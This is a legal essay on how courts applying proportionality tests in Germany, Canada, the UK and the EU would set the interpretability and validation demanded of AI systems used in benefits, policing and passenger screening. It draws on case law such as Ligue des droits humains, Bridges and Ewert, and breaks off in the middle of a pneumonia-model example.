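# How proportionality tests would set the interpretability demanded of high-stakes AI

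## The proportionality test and the explanation of AI decisions

In a proportionality test, a court asks, in order, whether a measure that limits a right has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and balanced. Prussian administrative courts developed an early form of the test in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later extended it to statutes. Courts in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union now use versions of it, as does the European Court of Human Rights. The test is not universal, and the United States Bill of Rights has no clause comparable to section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which permits limits on rights, as the Department of Justice Canada notes in its guide *Section 1*.

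Public authorities and companies use AI systems to make or support decisions about credit, benefits, policing and liberty. Someone who contests such a decision in a court that applies the proportionality test can force the authority to justify it, which will require evidence about the system. No court has laid down a general rule on whether that evidence must include an account of how the system reaches its outputs, or how good the account must be. Judges have ruled on particular laws and programmes, and any broader answer is an argument from the steps of the test.

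### The steps

A German case on coronavirus restrictions shows the steps of the test well. In April 2021 the federal parliament restricted private meetings in cities and districts where the seven-day rate of new infections reached 100. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) upheld the restrictions. Lawyers call any act that limits a protected right an interference, and it needs justification. A rule against visiting relatives is plainly an interference. The judges began with the aim of the restrictions, which was to protect life and health and keep hospitals working.

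To assess suitability, judges check whether the measure contributes to its aim. The experts the court consulted agreed that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, so there was little dispute on this point. German law in any case requires only a possibility that the measure will help, and judges consider what parliament could reasonably expect when it acted, regardless of what happened afterwards.

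The necessity step tests whether a less intrusive measure would serve the aim equally well. Under the German rule, a measure fails only if the milder alternative is clearly as effective in every respect and puts no greater burden on third parties or the public. The court found that vaccination could not replace the restrictions, because only 6.9% of the population had received two doses. Masks and distancing lowered the risk, but the court found no reliable evidence that they lowered it as much as staying apart did. A rule confined to public places would not have prevented people from infecting each other at home.

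In the last step, balancing, judges weigh the gain for the aim against the harm to the right. The court weighed a serious intrusion on family life against the danger to many lives, and it gave weight to the law's short duration and the exceptions parliament had written into it. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy expressed this weighing as a formula, although *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes how well his account fits the German decisions.

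The judgment also deals with uncertainty about a measure's effects. Where an interference is serious, the state may not simply resolve factual doubts against the people whose rights it limits. The court relaxes this rule when important interests are at stake and reliable knowledge is hard to get, and then asks only whether the legislature's forecast was tenable. But the freedom to act on a forecast shrinks the longer a measure runs, if the legislature could have gathered better evidence and did not. The judgment concerned a pandemic law, but its reasoning extends fairly easily to an authority that has run an AI system for years and never measured its results.

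### The national forms

Elsewhere the steps are much the same, but the wording differs, and some of the differences can decide a case.

| Form | Legitimate aim | Suitability | Necessity | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German constitutional law | A legitimate purpose | A possibility that the measure helps | No milder means is clearly as effective in every respect | The more severe the interference, the weightier the grounds for it |
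| *R. v. Oakes*, Canada | A "pressing and substantial" objective | "Rational connection" | "Minimal impairment": no less harmful means would achieve the objective in a real and substantial manner | The good effects outweigh the bad |
| *Bank Mellat*, United Kingdom | An aim important enough to justify interference with a fundamental right | Rational connection | No less intrusive measure would do without compromising the aim | A fair balance between the individual's rights and the general interest |
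| Article 52(1), EU Charter | An objective of general interest, or the rights of others | The limit must "genuinely meet" the objective | The limit must be "necessary" | "Subject to the principle of proportionality" |
| Article 8(2), European Convention | One of a list of aims | Part of "necessary in a democratic society" | Part of the same phrase | Part of the same phrase |

The Canadian form of the test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). A statute presumed that anyone who possessed narcotics meant to traffic in them, and the accused invoked the presumption of innocence. Somewhat similarly, an AI scoring model infers one fact about a person from another. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the government must prove its justification on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), usually with cogent evidence. Its stated objective cannot merely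 describe the means, so "to use automated risk scoring" would not count. Courts have also traditionally refused to accept cost or administrative convenience alone as an objective.

Canadian judges have called the rational connection step "not particularly onerous". Minimal impairment is harder for the government to pass, because an alternative counts if it would achieve the objective in a real and substantial manner, even if it doesn't match the chosen measure exactly. A German claimant has to show more, and the difference matters whenever a milder means works nearly as well. Canadian measures almost never fail at the final balancing step. The department's guide, current to December 2024, lists only one Supreme Court case, *R. v. K.R.J.*, in which a measure passed every earlier step and failed there.

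Canadian courts apply the *Oakes* test to statutes and other general rules. When an official exercises discretion in a single case, they use a separate framework and ask, on a standard of reasonableness, whether the decision proportionately balances the rights at stake. A challenge to one AI-supported decision could well fall under that framework, while a challenge to the law behind the system would fall under *Oakes*.

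The British form of the test is named after Bank Mellat, an Iranian commercial bank. In 2009 the Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with the bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the bank on the substance by five votes to four. The majority objected that comparable banks posed the same risk and the Treasury had not explained why it singled out this one. Later courts cite Lord Reed's statement of the test's four questions. He dissented on the result, but the majority endorsed his formulation.

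The latest authoritative statement on proportionality is the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), on sanctions against a businessman with Russian ties. The majority held that judges must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, even if the minister followed a proper procedure and acted rationally. But they gave ministers a wide margin of appreciation, meaning room for judgement that courts respect, and accepted "some plausible contribution" to the aim as enough. Lord Leggatt dissented. He found no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and restraining Russia, and he thought judges better placed than ministers to say whether a restriction on liberty strikes a fair balance (Zybutz, 2025, *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects*).

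It is doubtful that much of the majority's deference would extend to a benefits office, because it rested on foreign policy and national security, and a welfare department has no special knowledge of either. But courts also defer for other reasons. Canadian courts tend to defer on complex social policy and on claims that require high public spending, and they generally refuse to defer in criminal law, where the state is the individual's sole opponent. If courts followed that pattern, a police system would face closer review than an equally accurate benefits system.

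Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on rights only if the law provides for them, they respect the essence of the right, and they are necessary and genuinely meet a recognised objective (European Union, 2012). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) links this article to Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8(2) allows an authority to interfere with private life only in accordance with the law and where "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the listed aims, which include public safety, the prevention of crime and the economic well-being of the country. To decide whether an interference is necessary in this sense, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether a pressing social need exists and whether the response is proportionate to it. The court seldom treats suitability and necessity as separate steps.

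### Who has to pass the test

Fundamental rights primarily bind the state. In the United Kingdom, a public authority that violates a Convention right breaches section 6(1) of the Human Rights Act, and the judges in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, an earlier stage of the *Shvidler* litigation, explained that whether it has done so often depends on proportionality. The EU Charter binds the Union's institutions, but it binds member states only when they are implementing Union law, a limit that ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, discusses at length.

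The deployer is the authority or company that uses an AI system to make or support decisions, the provider is the company that develops the system and places it on the market, and the affected person is the person the decision is about. The affected person can invoke fundamental rights directly against a city or a police force, but usually not against a private deployer, such as a bank that refuses her a loan. Legislatures regulate private deployers through statutes instead, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which includes a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Courts interpret such statutes in the light of the Charter, so proportionality questions arise in these cases too.

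An interference is usually easy to find. The EDPS (2020) treats the collection, storage, use or disclosure of personal data as in itself a limitation of the right to data protection. Almost any system that scores individuals would do at least one of these.

### What exactly the court reviews

A court hearing a dispute over an AI decision may have to review three acts: the use of an opaque system, a refusal to explain it, and a law that requires someone to explain it. The proportionality test has the same steps for each, but the aim, the burden and the useful evidence differ.

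In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held unconstitutional the provisions that let police in the two states run automated analysis across their stored data. The court accepted the laws' aim, suitability and necessity in a few paragraphs and decided the case on balancing. It reasoned that an interference becomes more severe when the connections that software makes are difficult to scrutinise, because neither the individual's legal protection nor official oversight can work unless errors can be found and corrected. Under the ruling, the police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards that make up for the reduced scrutiny.

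The court did not hold that every police system must be interpretable. It treated difficulty of scrutiny as one factor among several, along with the amount of data, the error rate and the risk of discrimination. It was also reviewing statutory powers rather than a particular model. Hesse used only an algorithm at the time, according to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, but the law was loose enough to allow AI, and the judges set their standards on the premise that the police would use it.

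An authority may be entitled to use a model but not to withhold an explanation of its decisions, so a refusal to explain needs its own justification. The refusal will usually also have a different aim, such as stopping people from gaming the checks or protecting the provider's trade secrets. The less restrictive alternatives to consider are then partial disclosure, or disclosure to a judge or an independent expert. The authority cannot answer a complaint about the refusal with performance figures, because the affected person may accept them all and still want to know why the model picked her.

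When a law requires a company to explain its AI system, the company becomes the party whose interests are burdened, including its freedom to run its business and perhaps its secrets. The state must then show that explanations serve a legitimate aim, that they work, and that no lighter duty would do as well. A proportionality test can therefore weigh against requiring explanations as well as for it, and the same finding can help parties with opposing aims. If researchers show that a popular explanation method often gives a wrong account of the model, this helps a person who objects to the model's use, because the promised safeguard is weak. It also helps a company that objects to the duty, because a legislature can hardly defend requiring companies to give wrong accounts.

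### Opaque models and their explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. The usual example is a scorecard, which awards points for each of a short list of factors, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. A person could do the calculation by hand. With an opaque model, people cannot directly follow how the inputs produce the output, or are not allowed to see it.

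That definition covers two situations. In the first, a provider withholds the points of a scorecard, which makes even a simple scorecard opaque to the affected person. A court can fix this by ordering disclosure. In the second, the model is a large neural network that readers would not understand even if the provider published every number inside it. A court can then only ask for some other kind of evidence or for a different model.

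Opacity differs from complexity because it depends not only on the model but also on who is examining it and with what access. A program that applies benefit regulations may contain thousands of rules and still let an expert trace any one claim through them line by line, although the claimant may find it impenetrable. The Federal Constitutional Court observed in 2023 that even rigidly programmed systems, which do not learn, can be largely beyond scrutiny for users and affected persons alike. In the court's view, machine learning makes the problem worse because a system can move steadily away from what its programmers wrote.

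When nobody can follow a model directly, engineers offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model has produced its output. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Because a separate method generates the explanation, it can be wrong. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. For example, a model might flag a woman mainly because of her postcode, while the explanation method attributes the flag to her late paperwork because the two tend to occur together in the data. She could believe this explanation, file on time the next year, and still be flagged.

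### Causes and justifications

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model's output does not settle whether the decision is legally justified, because it gives the causes of the output rather than the legal grounds for the decision. For example, "The model selected you because you moved house twice" may be true, but moving house twice is not a legal ground for stopping a benefit. Conversely, "You earned more than the limit in March" may justify recovering the money even if the model selected the case because of an irrelevant feature.

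Courts that apply the proportionality test mostly examine justifications. In *Shvidler*, ministers had kept the sanctions under constant review, and the UK Supreme Court considered evidence that they filed after the original decision. Considering later evidence makes much more sense if the question is whether the state can defend the measure than if it is what motivated the minister at the time. But in *Bank Mellat*, the majority counted it against the Treasury that its case in court differed from the one ministers had put to Parliament and was partly inconsistent with it. The minority did not find the mismatch decisive. A later justification can therefore count, but judges may trust it less when it departs from the reasons given at the time.

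So a deployer may sometimes pass the test without any causal account of its model. Human officials are opaque too, and no court demands a record of what went on in a caseworker's head. But a causal account matters when the complaint is about what caused the output. If a man alleges that a model marked him down for his nationality, a lawful reason found afterwards for checking him does not refute the allegation. A court can question a caseworker about such an allegation, but with an opaque model it has to rely on tests and explanation methods, and on how faithful they are.

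### A worked example: the benefits office

This example applies the steps to a hypothetical city that pays benefits to 100,000 people and overpays 2,000 of them. Its staff can check 5,000 recipients. The city has three ways to choose whom to check, including an opaque model and an interpretable scorecard with 12 factors.

| How the city chooses the 5,000 | Overpayments that the checks find |
|---|---|
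| At random | 100 |
| With the opaque model | 1,000 |
| With the 12-factor scorecard | 950 |

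## Legal basis and effective remedy, which are not weighed

In the benefits example, the opaque model finds 50 more overpayments than the scorecard. A court would consider that difference when it compares the two systems or weighs gains against harms, but some requirements apply however useful a measure is. The measure needs a sufficiently clear legal basis and must leave the essence of the right intact. The authority must give reasons for its decision, and the affected person must have a remedy that works. If a remedy cannot work against a model that nobody understands, these requirements would set a minimum level of interpretability, regardless of the model's accuracy. That argument rests mainly on a judgment about airline passengers.

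### The passenger-data judgment

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking. It contains the itinerary, seat, luggage weight, payment details and meal requests (Kuşkonmaz, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, 2023). Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national police unit, which screens passengers by computer before they arrive or depart. The unit compares the records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out suspects the police do not yet know. Janneke Gerards's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger on a common drug-trafficking route who bought a ticket at the last moment and paid in cash.

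The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian organisation, sued to annul the national law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive, but only by reading many limits into it.

The judges began with the legal basis. Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any limit on a right to be provided for by law, so the legislation must itself define the scope of the interference, though it may use terms open enough to cover changing circumstances. The directive listed the data and set purposes and rules for their use. Beyond that, the judges said, the question of legal basis was "largely the same" as whether the legislation contained clear and precise rules. They treat the need for such rules as part of proportionality and consider it more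 important when processing is automated. The legal basis is therefore less separate from the proportionality test than the wording of Article 52(1) suggests. The requirement for a legal basis also does little for interpretability by itself, since a parliament could authorise an opaque neural network in clear terms.

The essence of a right is the core that no public interest can justify taking away. The CJEU found that the directive left it intact because passenger records reveal only certain aspects of a person's life, mostly related to air travel, and because the directive forbids processing sensitive data, limits what the records can be used for and requires security measures. None of these points depends on whether anyone can understand the screening, so an opaque model working on the same data would probably have passed this check too.

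The court turns to artificial intelligence later in the judgment, in paragraph 194, where it interprets the word "pre-determined". If the criteria must exist in advance, the system cannot rewrite them as it goes along. The directive therefore rules out "self-learning systems" that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". So far the court objects only to such changes, and its objection rests on one word in one directive.

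In paragraph 195, the court adds an objection to opacity. Under the directive, an official must individually review every match. This review matters because in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people whom the screening flagged turned out to be false matches. The court reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why an AI program had produced a match, which could make the review pointless. It was following its Advocate General, who proposes a solution before the judges decide. *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports his view that human review is effective only if it is possible to understand why the algorithm produced the match. A passenger who cannot learn why the program picked her may also be unable to show that it discriminated, and so may lose the effective judicial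 remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees.

The court then set out what an effective remedy requires. Under paragraph 210, the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that she can decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not show her the criteria at that stage. If she sues, paragraph 211 entitles the judge to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs. The passenger is entitled to examine them too, except where state security is under threat, an exception the court did not make for the judge.

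### Whether the judgment bars all machine learning

A machine-learning model derives its criteria from past cases during training. Its developers can then freeze it, so that it applies the same rule to every later passenger, or let it keep updating from new data. Lawyers disagree about whether the CJEU excluded frozen models as well as updating ones.

Kuşkonmaz calls the judgment a "de facto ban" on machine-learning algorithms. She takes pre-determined criteria to mean rules that designers write into the system, which excludes patterns found in data. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, announced in *Court ruling on passenger data* that authorities could no longer use black-box machine learning to score passengers.

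Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, answers that, strictly speaking, the court prohibited only self-learning algorithms that change their criteria without human intervention or review, and those too opaque for an effective remedy. A system might pass if it gave satisfactory reasons or if people intervened in its learning. Thönnes does not welcome this, and warns that security agencies could avoid the prohibition by choosing the right kind of system. Gerards takes a middle position. She finds paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" and thinks it allows machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions.

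The court has not settled the matter. Biltgen, one of the judges who decided the case, restated the ruling in a 2024 speech, *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, including its qualification about human intervention, but did not discuss frozen models.

The narrower reading fits paragraph 194 better. If the judges had meant to exclude all machine learning, they would not have needed to describe systems that change themselves without review. But freezing a model does not remove the court's objection in paragraph 195. The court refers there to "such technology", meaning self-learning systems, but it objects to their opacity, and a frozen neural network is as hard to understand as one that updates itself. The court also required that the criteria cover exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and that they not discriminate even indirectly. An authority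 could hardly show this for a model whose criteria it cannot state. On the best reading, then, the court excludes a fixed model if nobody can find out why it flagged a passenger, but not merely because it learned from data.

Even on this reading, a deployer with good evidence that people can understand its model could argue that the court's concern does not apply. The judges wrote that understanding a match "might be impossible" and that the technology "may deprive" people of a remedy. These statements are about AI in general, and the Advocate General had noted that the passenger screening did not involve self-learning systems.

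The word "pre-determined" has no force outside passenger screening unless another law uses it. The reasoning about remedies applies more widely, because Article 47 applies wherever authorities implement Union law. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula argue that the court's standards suit other systems that search large pools of data for threats, since these share many of the same risks. No holding in the case covers a benefits office, so whether the standards suit one is open to argument.

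### The French decision on self-learning algorithms

Four years earlier, France's Constitutional Council considered self-learning algorithms in ordinary administration. A new law extended the cases in which authorities could make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Its challengers objected that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so the administration would not know which rules it had applied. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the provision, but only because it came with safeguards.

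An authority that decides by algorithm alone may apply only rules and criteria that it has defined in advance. It must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If the person appeals within the administration, the official who hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. If the person goes to court, the judge can demand to know the algorithm's characteristics. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

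Under paragraph 71, the authority must have enough control over the algorithm, and over any changes in it, to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to her. The Council therefore concluded that a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

The French judges derived the restriction on self-learning from the duty to explain, whereas the CJEU started from the word "pre-determined" and added opacity as a further reason. The French decision is therefore clearer about fixed models. Under it, an authority that freezes and validates a neural network must still explain in detail how the network treated the claimant.

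The Council also ruled that an authority may not decide by an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret. This rule involves no weighing, whereas under the CJEU's later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment on credit scores, a court or regulator weighs the secret against the person's right to information.

In another respect the French rule is much weaker, because it covers only full automation. An authority can avoid it by having an official take the decision with the algorithm's help. The CJEU, by contrast, excluded self-learning systems even though an official reviews every match. However, the Défenseur des droits (2025), France's ombudsman, notes that the obligations from a 2016 law on digital government apply whenever an agency uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision. They include disclosure duties, which Lanna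 (2026) describes in *France*. But Lanna lists control over the algorithm and a detailed, intelligible explanation among the conditions for full automation.

### The duty to give reasons

In EU law, the duty to give reasons exists so that individuals can challenge decisions and courts can review them. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on how the duty applies when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions, concluded that the duty was a useful starting point but left several aspects unclear, and that neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act, then a draft, filled the gaps.

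It is unclear whether the reasons must include the causes of the model's output. They do not have to if the caseworker has an independent legal ground, such as income above the limit. But if the caseworker has only a high score, the city has no reason to give until someone can explain what produced the score.

The CJEU faced a similar problem in 2006, in a case that Biltgen recounts. Spain had refused a visa and entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens, solely because German authorities had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a shared border and police database. The alerts gave no reasons. The court held the refusals unlawful because Spain had to check for itself whether the two posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat, and Germany had to supply further information for that purpose. The case was decided under free movement law and involved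 no AI, but an official who receives an unexplained flag from a model is in much the same position as the Spanish authorities. The official can fix the problem in the same way, by finding independent grounds, even if the model remains as opaque as before.

### Whether there is an absolute minimum

The argument for an absolute minimum of interpretability can be set out in four steps:

1. A person whom a decision harms must have an effective remedy, whatever the benefits of the decision.
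2. A remedy is effective only if she can make an informed choice about going to court, and if the court can examine the grounds, including how the program works.
3. If nobody can find out why a model produced its output, she cannot make that choice and the court cannot examine the grounds.
4. So no authority may use such a model against her, however accurate it is.

The CJEU accepted something close to the first two steps for passenger data, but its exception for state security shows that the affected person's access to the grounds can be limited. Only the judge's access might be absolute.

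The third step is the weak one because it does not hold for every complaint. Suppose the claimant says the city was wrong to stop her benefit. The court can ask for the legal grounds and, if the city has none, set the decision aside. The remedy then works even though nobody has understood the model. French administrative appeals offer similar protection because the official has to find some basis for the decision besides the algorithm.

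The step is much more convincing if she complains that the model picked her because of her origin, since a lawful ground found afterwards does not answer that complaint. Experts could rerun the model on her file with a different nationality and compare the results, which requires access to the model but no understanding of its internal workings. That test would miss a model that uses her address as a stand-in for her origin, a risk that Thönnes and Vavoula point out. Detecting this requires knowing which inputs mattered and what they stand for.

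These requirements therefore support a minimum that would apply when the authority relies on the output without independent grounds, or when the person complains about what caused the output. In those cases, people would have to approve every change to the model, and the authority would have to keep the version it used. Its staff would have to be able to identify the factors behind an individual output reliably enough to catch errors and discrimination. The affected person would need enough information to decide whether to sue, and the court would need access to the program itself. No court has stated the minimum in this form. It would permit complex models, but not a model that the deployer can defend only with accuracy figures.

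A fixed model with a post-hoc explanation could meet this minimum if the explanation is faithful in the individual case. If it is only plausible, the affected person might decide whether to sue based on a false account of the facts. The court would also need the model, because experts cannot test faithfulness from the explanation alone. Whether existing methods are faithful enough is an empirical question.

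For passenger screening, even a faithful explanation may not be enough, because the directive requires criteria that exist before the match and the explanation comes after it. A judge might well doubt that anyone had "determined" criteria that nobody could state until the model had applied them, even if the authority argued that every number in the frozen model was fixed in advance.

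## Suitability and the evidence that a system works

A system can have a clear legal basis and leave people an effective remedy, yet still fail to advance its aim. Courts check for this at the suitability step, where they require only a rational connection to the aim or, in Germany, just a possibility that the measure helps. Neither standard sets a minimum contribution or specifies whether anyone must know how the measure achieves it.

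### Applying the threshold to the benefits office

The city's opaque model easily passes the suitability test, because 20% of the checks on people it selects find an overpayment, compared with 2% of random checks. But 4,000 of the 5,000 people it selects have received the right amount and have to answer the city's questions anyway.

A system that is wrong four times out of five can still be suitable, though one of them might argue otherwise. In the passenger-data case, the CJEU accepted that an even higher share of false matches limited the suitability of the screening, but did not think it made the screening unsuitable. The model also misses half of the 2,000 overpayments, but that doesn't make it unsuitable either, because a measure may achieve its aim in part. The needless checks count later, when a court weighs them against the money recovered.

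How well a model must perform to pass the suitability test depends largely on how the court defines the measure. If the measure is checking recipients, random selection would also pass, so the model's quality hardly matters. If the measure is using personal data to single people out, the model has to do better than random selection, because otherwise the profiling adds nothing. The second definition seems better when the person is complaining about the profiling.

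Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published this comparison for a real system, a machine-learning model that picks out risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk in 2024–25 as a randomised control group. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials rejected. The National Audit Office had put the potential losses at £100 million a year, and most of the later reduction in fraud came from other measures. A court that asks only for a plausible contribution would accept the model on either figure, though "three times as effective" gives little idea of how much the model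 contributes.

### Validation on the people concerned

Most providers can produce an accuracy figure, but its value as evidence depends on how they obtained it. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) distinguish three kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether the output measures what the deployer says it measures. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied, and external validity concerns whether that support carries over to the deployer's setting and the people in it. Their main example is an employer whose model predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. If managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, even perfect predictions would not support that interpretation, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or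 better offers.

One argument is that a benefit should count in a proportionality test only as far as the evidence supports the inference behind it. This argument builds on the Indian Supreme Court's privacy judgment in *Puttaswamy* but goes beyond what the court held. The requirement is stricter than the usual suitability threshold and better suited to the balancing step, where the size of the benefit matters.

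Construct validity is hard to establish for the benefits office because the city knows about overpayments only in files that someone has checked. If caseworkers mostly checked single parents, the records contain many overpaid single parents and few overpaid couples, and a model trained on them may have learned to predict whom caseworkers suspected rather than who was overpaid. Testing the model on more of the same records would not reveal this.

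Random checks would show how common overpayments are among people the model doesn't flag. If the city reserved 500 of its 5,000 checks for people chosen at random, and dropped the 500 lowest-scoring people from the model's list, it would find at most about 90 fewer overpayments a year. However, the random sample would contain only about 10 overpayments, and by chance alone the number could easily be 5 or 15, so the city would need several years of results before it could say much about any one group.

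The people who check the cases can also bias the evidence, because a caseworker who knows that the model rated a file as high risk may search harder and find more. DWP seems to have guarded against this. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the British campaign group Foxglove, says that caseworkers receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases and do not see the scores.

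### Error rates by group

An overall result can hide a group for which the system does not work at all. Suppose that 10,000 of the city's recipients belong to an ethnic minority, and that overpayments are equally common among them and everyone else, at 2%. The model's 1,000 successes could then look like this:

| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
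| People checked | 1,300 | 3,700 | 5,000 |
| Overpayments found | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |
| Share of checks that find one | 2% | 26% | 20% |
| Share of correctly paid people checked | 13% | 3% | 4% |

Within the minority, the model does no better than random selection, and it sends caseworkers to correctly paid people about four times as often as in the rest of the population. The total is the same as before. A lawyer for someone in the minority could argue that the profiling has no rational connection to the aim in that client's case, whatever it achieves elsewhere. The lawyer could not make this argument without results by group.

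### Checks after deployment

Results can also differ between places that use similar technology. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The system scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, but it led directly to no arrests. That error rate is excellent, but it is not evidence that the system helped to catch anyone.

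In Croydon, in south London, fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The arrests are direct evidence that the cameras contribute to their purpose. The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year, which is weaker evidence because crime might have fallen anyway.

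The rail trial may have been suitable when it began, since a trial is a sensible way to test whether a system helps. But under the rule on forecasts from the German coronavirus case, police who continued for years with similar results, in the same places and with the same kind of list, would find it increasingly hard to rely on their initial hopes.

### Two judgments on unverified tools

Courts in Britain and Canada have ruled against authorities that used tools without checking them. Both rulings rest on statutory duties rather than proportionality.

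In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales heard a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition on two occasions when Bridges was nearby. He won mainly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges did not need to consider proportionality once they had found no sufficient legal basis, but they had heard full argument on it and rejected his challenge on that ground. Both sides accepted that the technology was rationally connected to its aim, so the judges did not have to decide whether it was suitable.

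Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court agreed with him that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was. One officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. White people accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias.

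The judges replied that these were the wrong statistics, because nobody knew the make-up of the crowd. If 99.5% of the people scanned had been white, for example, the same alerts would mean that the system falsely flagged everyone else at about three times the rate for white people. The police could not supply the crowd's make-up because they deleted the data of people who triggered no alert, to protect their privacy. They therefore could not measure bias from their own deployments and would have needed a separate test on faces of known sex and ethnicity.

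The police argued that officers reviewed every match, but the court pointed out that people also make mistakes in identification. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges thought this might be understandable, but it did not release the police from a duty that they could not delegate. The fact that the deployments were a trial did not excuse the police either. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans to make clear that police technology needs independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. This is still a proposal, part of the framework outlined in its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

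The Canadian case came closer to the suitability question. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner who had spent more than 30 years in federal custody, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service had known of concerns about this since 2000 but had not studied whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. It had studied other tools and stopped using them for that group.

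In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Correctional Service of Canada had breached its statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. Ewert did not have to prove that the service's risk-assessment tools gave wrong results. The government had defended the tools as objective and open to scientific validation, which the majority treated as one more reason to require the service to validate them. To keep using them, the service had at least to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The majority added that a faulty tool might underestimate risk and so endanger the public.

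Ewert's constitutional claim failed. He argued that the tools limited his liberty arbitrarily, contrary to section 7 of the Charter. To succeed, he had to prove that their use had no rational connection to the government's objective. His own expert could not say whether any cultural bias was slight or profound, and the court held that uncertainty about accuracy does not prove that there is no connection.

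The *Oakes* test uses the same phrase, but under section 1 the government has to show that there is a connection, whereas under section 7 the prisoner had to show that there was none. *Ewert* therefore does not settle whether the government could prove suitability without a validation study. The government might succeed, because the threshold is so low, but it would have to produce some evidence of its own.

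The judges in both cases wanted to know whether the tool worked equally well for everyone, and did not ask how it reached its results. The tools in Ewert included a checklist and a rating scale, which are far easier to follow than a neural network. A person could see how such a tool arrived at a score and still not know whether it predicted anything about Indigenous prisoners.

### Whether a court needs to know how a system works

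There is a good case that outcome data are enough to show suitability. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. As Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge, a randomised trial can show that using an AI system improves an outcome without a complete explanation of how the system works internally. If the city assigns some checks by model and others at random, then compares the results, it tests suitability directly, whereas an explanation tests it only indirectly. A list of sensible-looking factors may persuade a judge that a model works when it doesn't, and a factor that looks odd may still predict well.

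Outcome data usually come from the past, and a model can rely on a pattern that disappears once the model is in use. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known example, from the 1990s, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler method that produced readable rules from the same data had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

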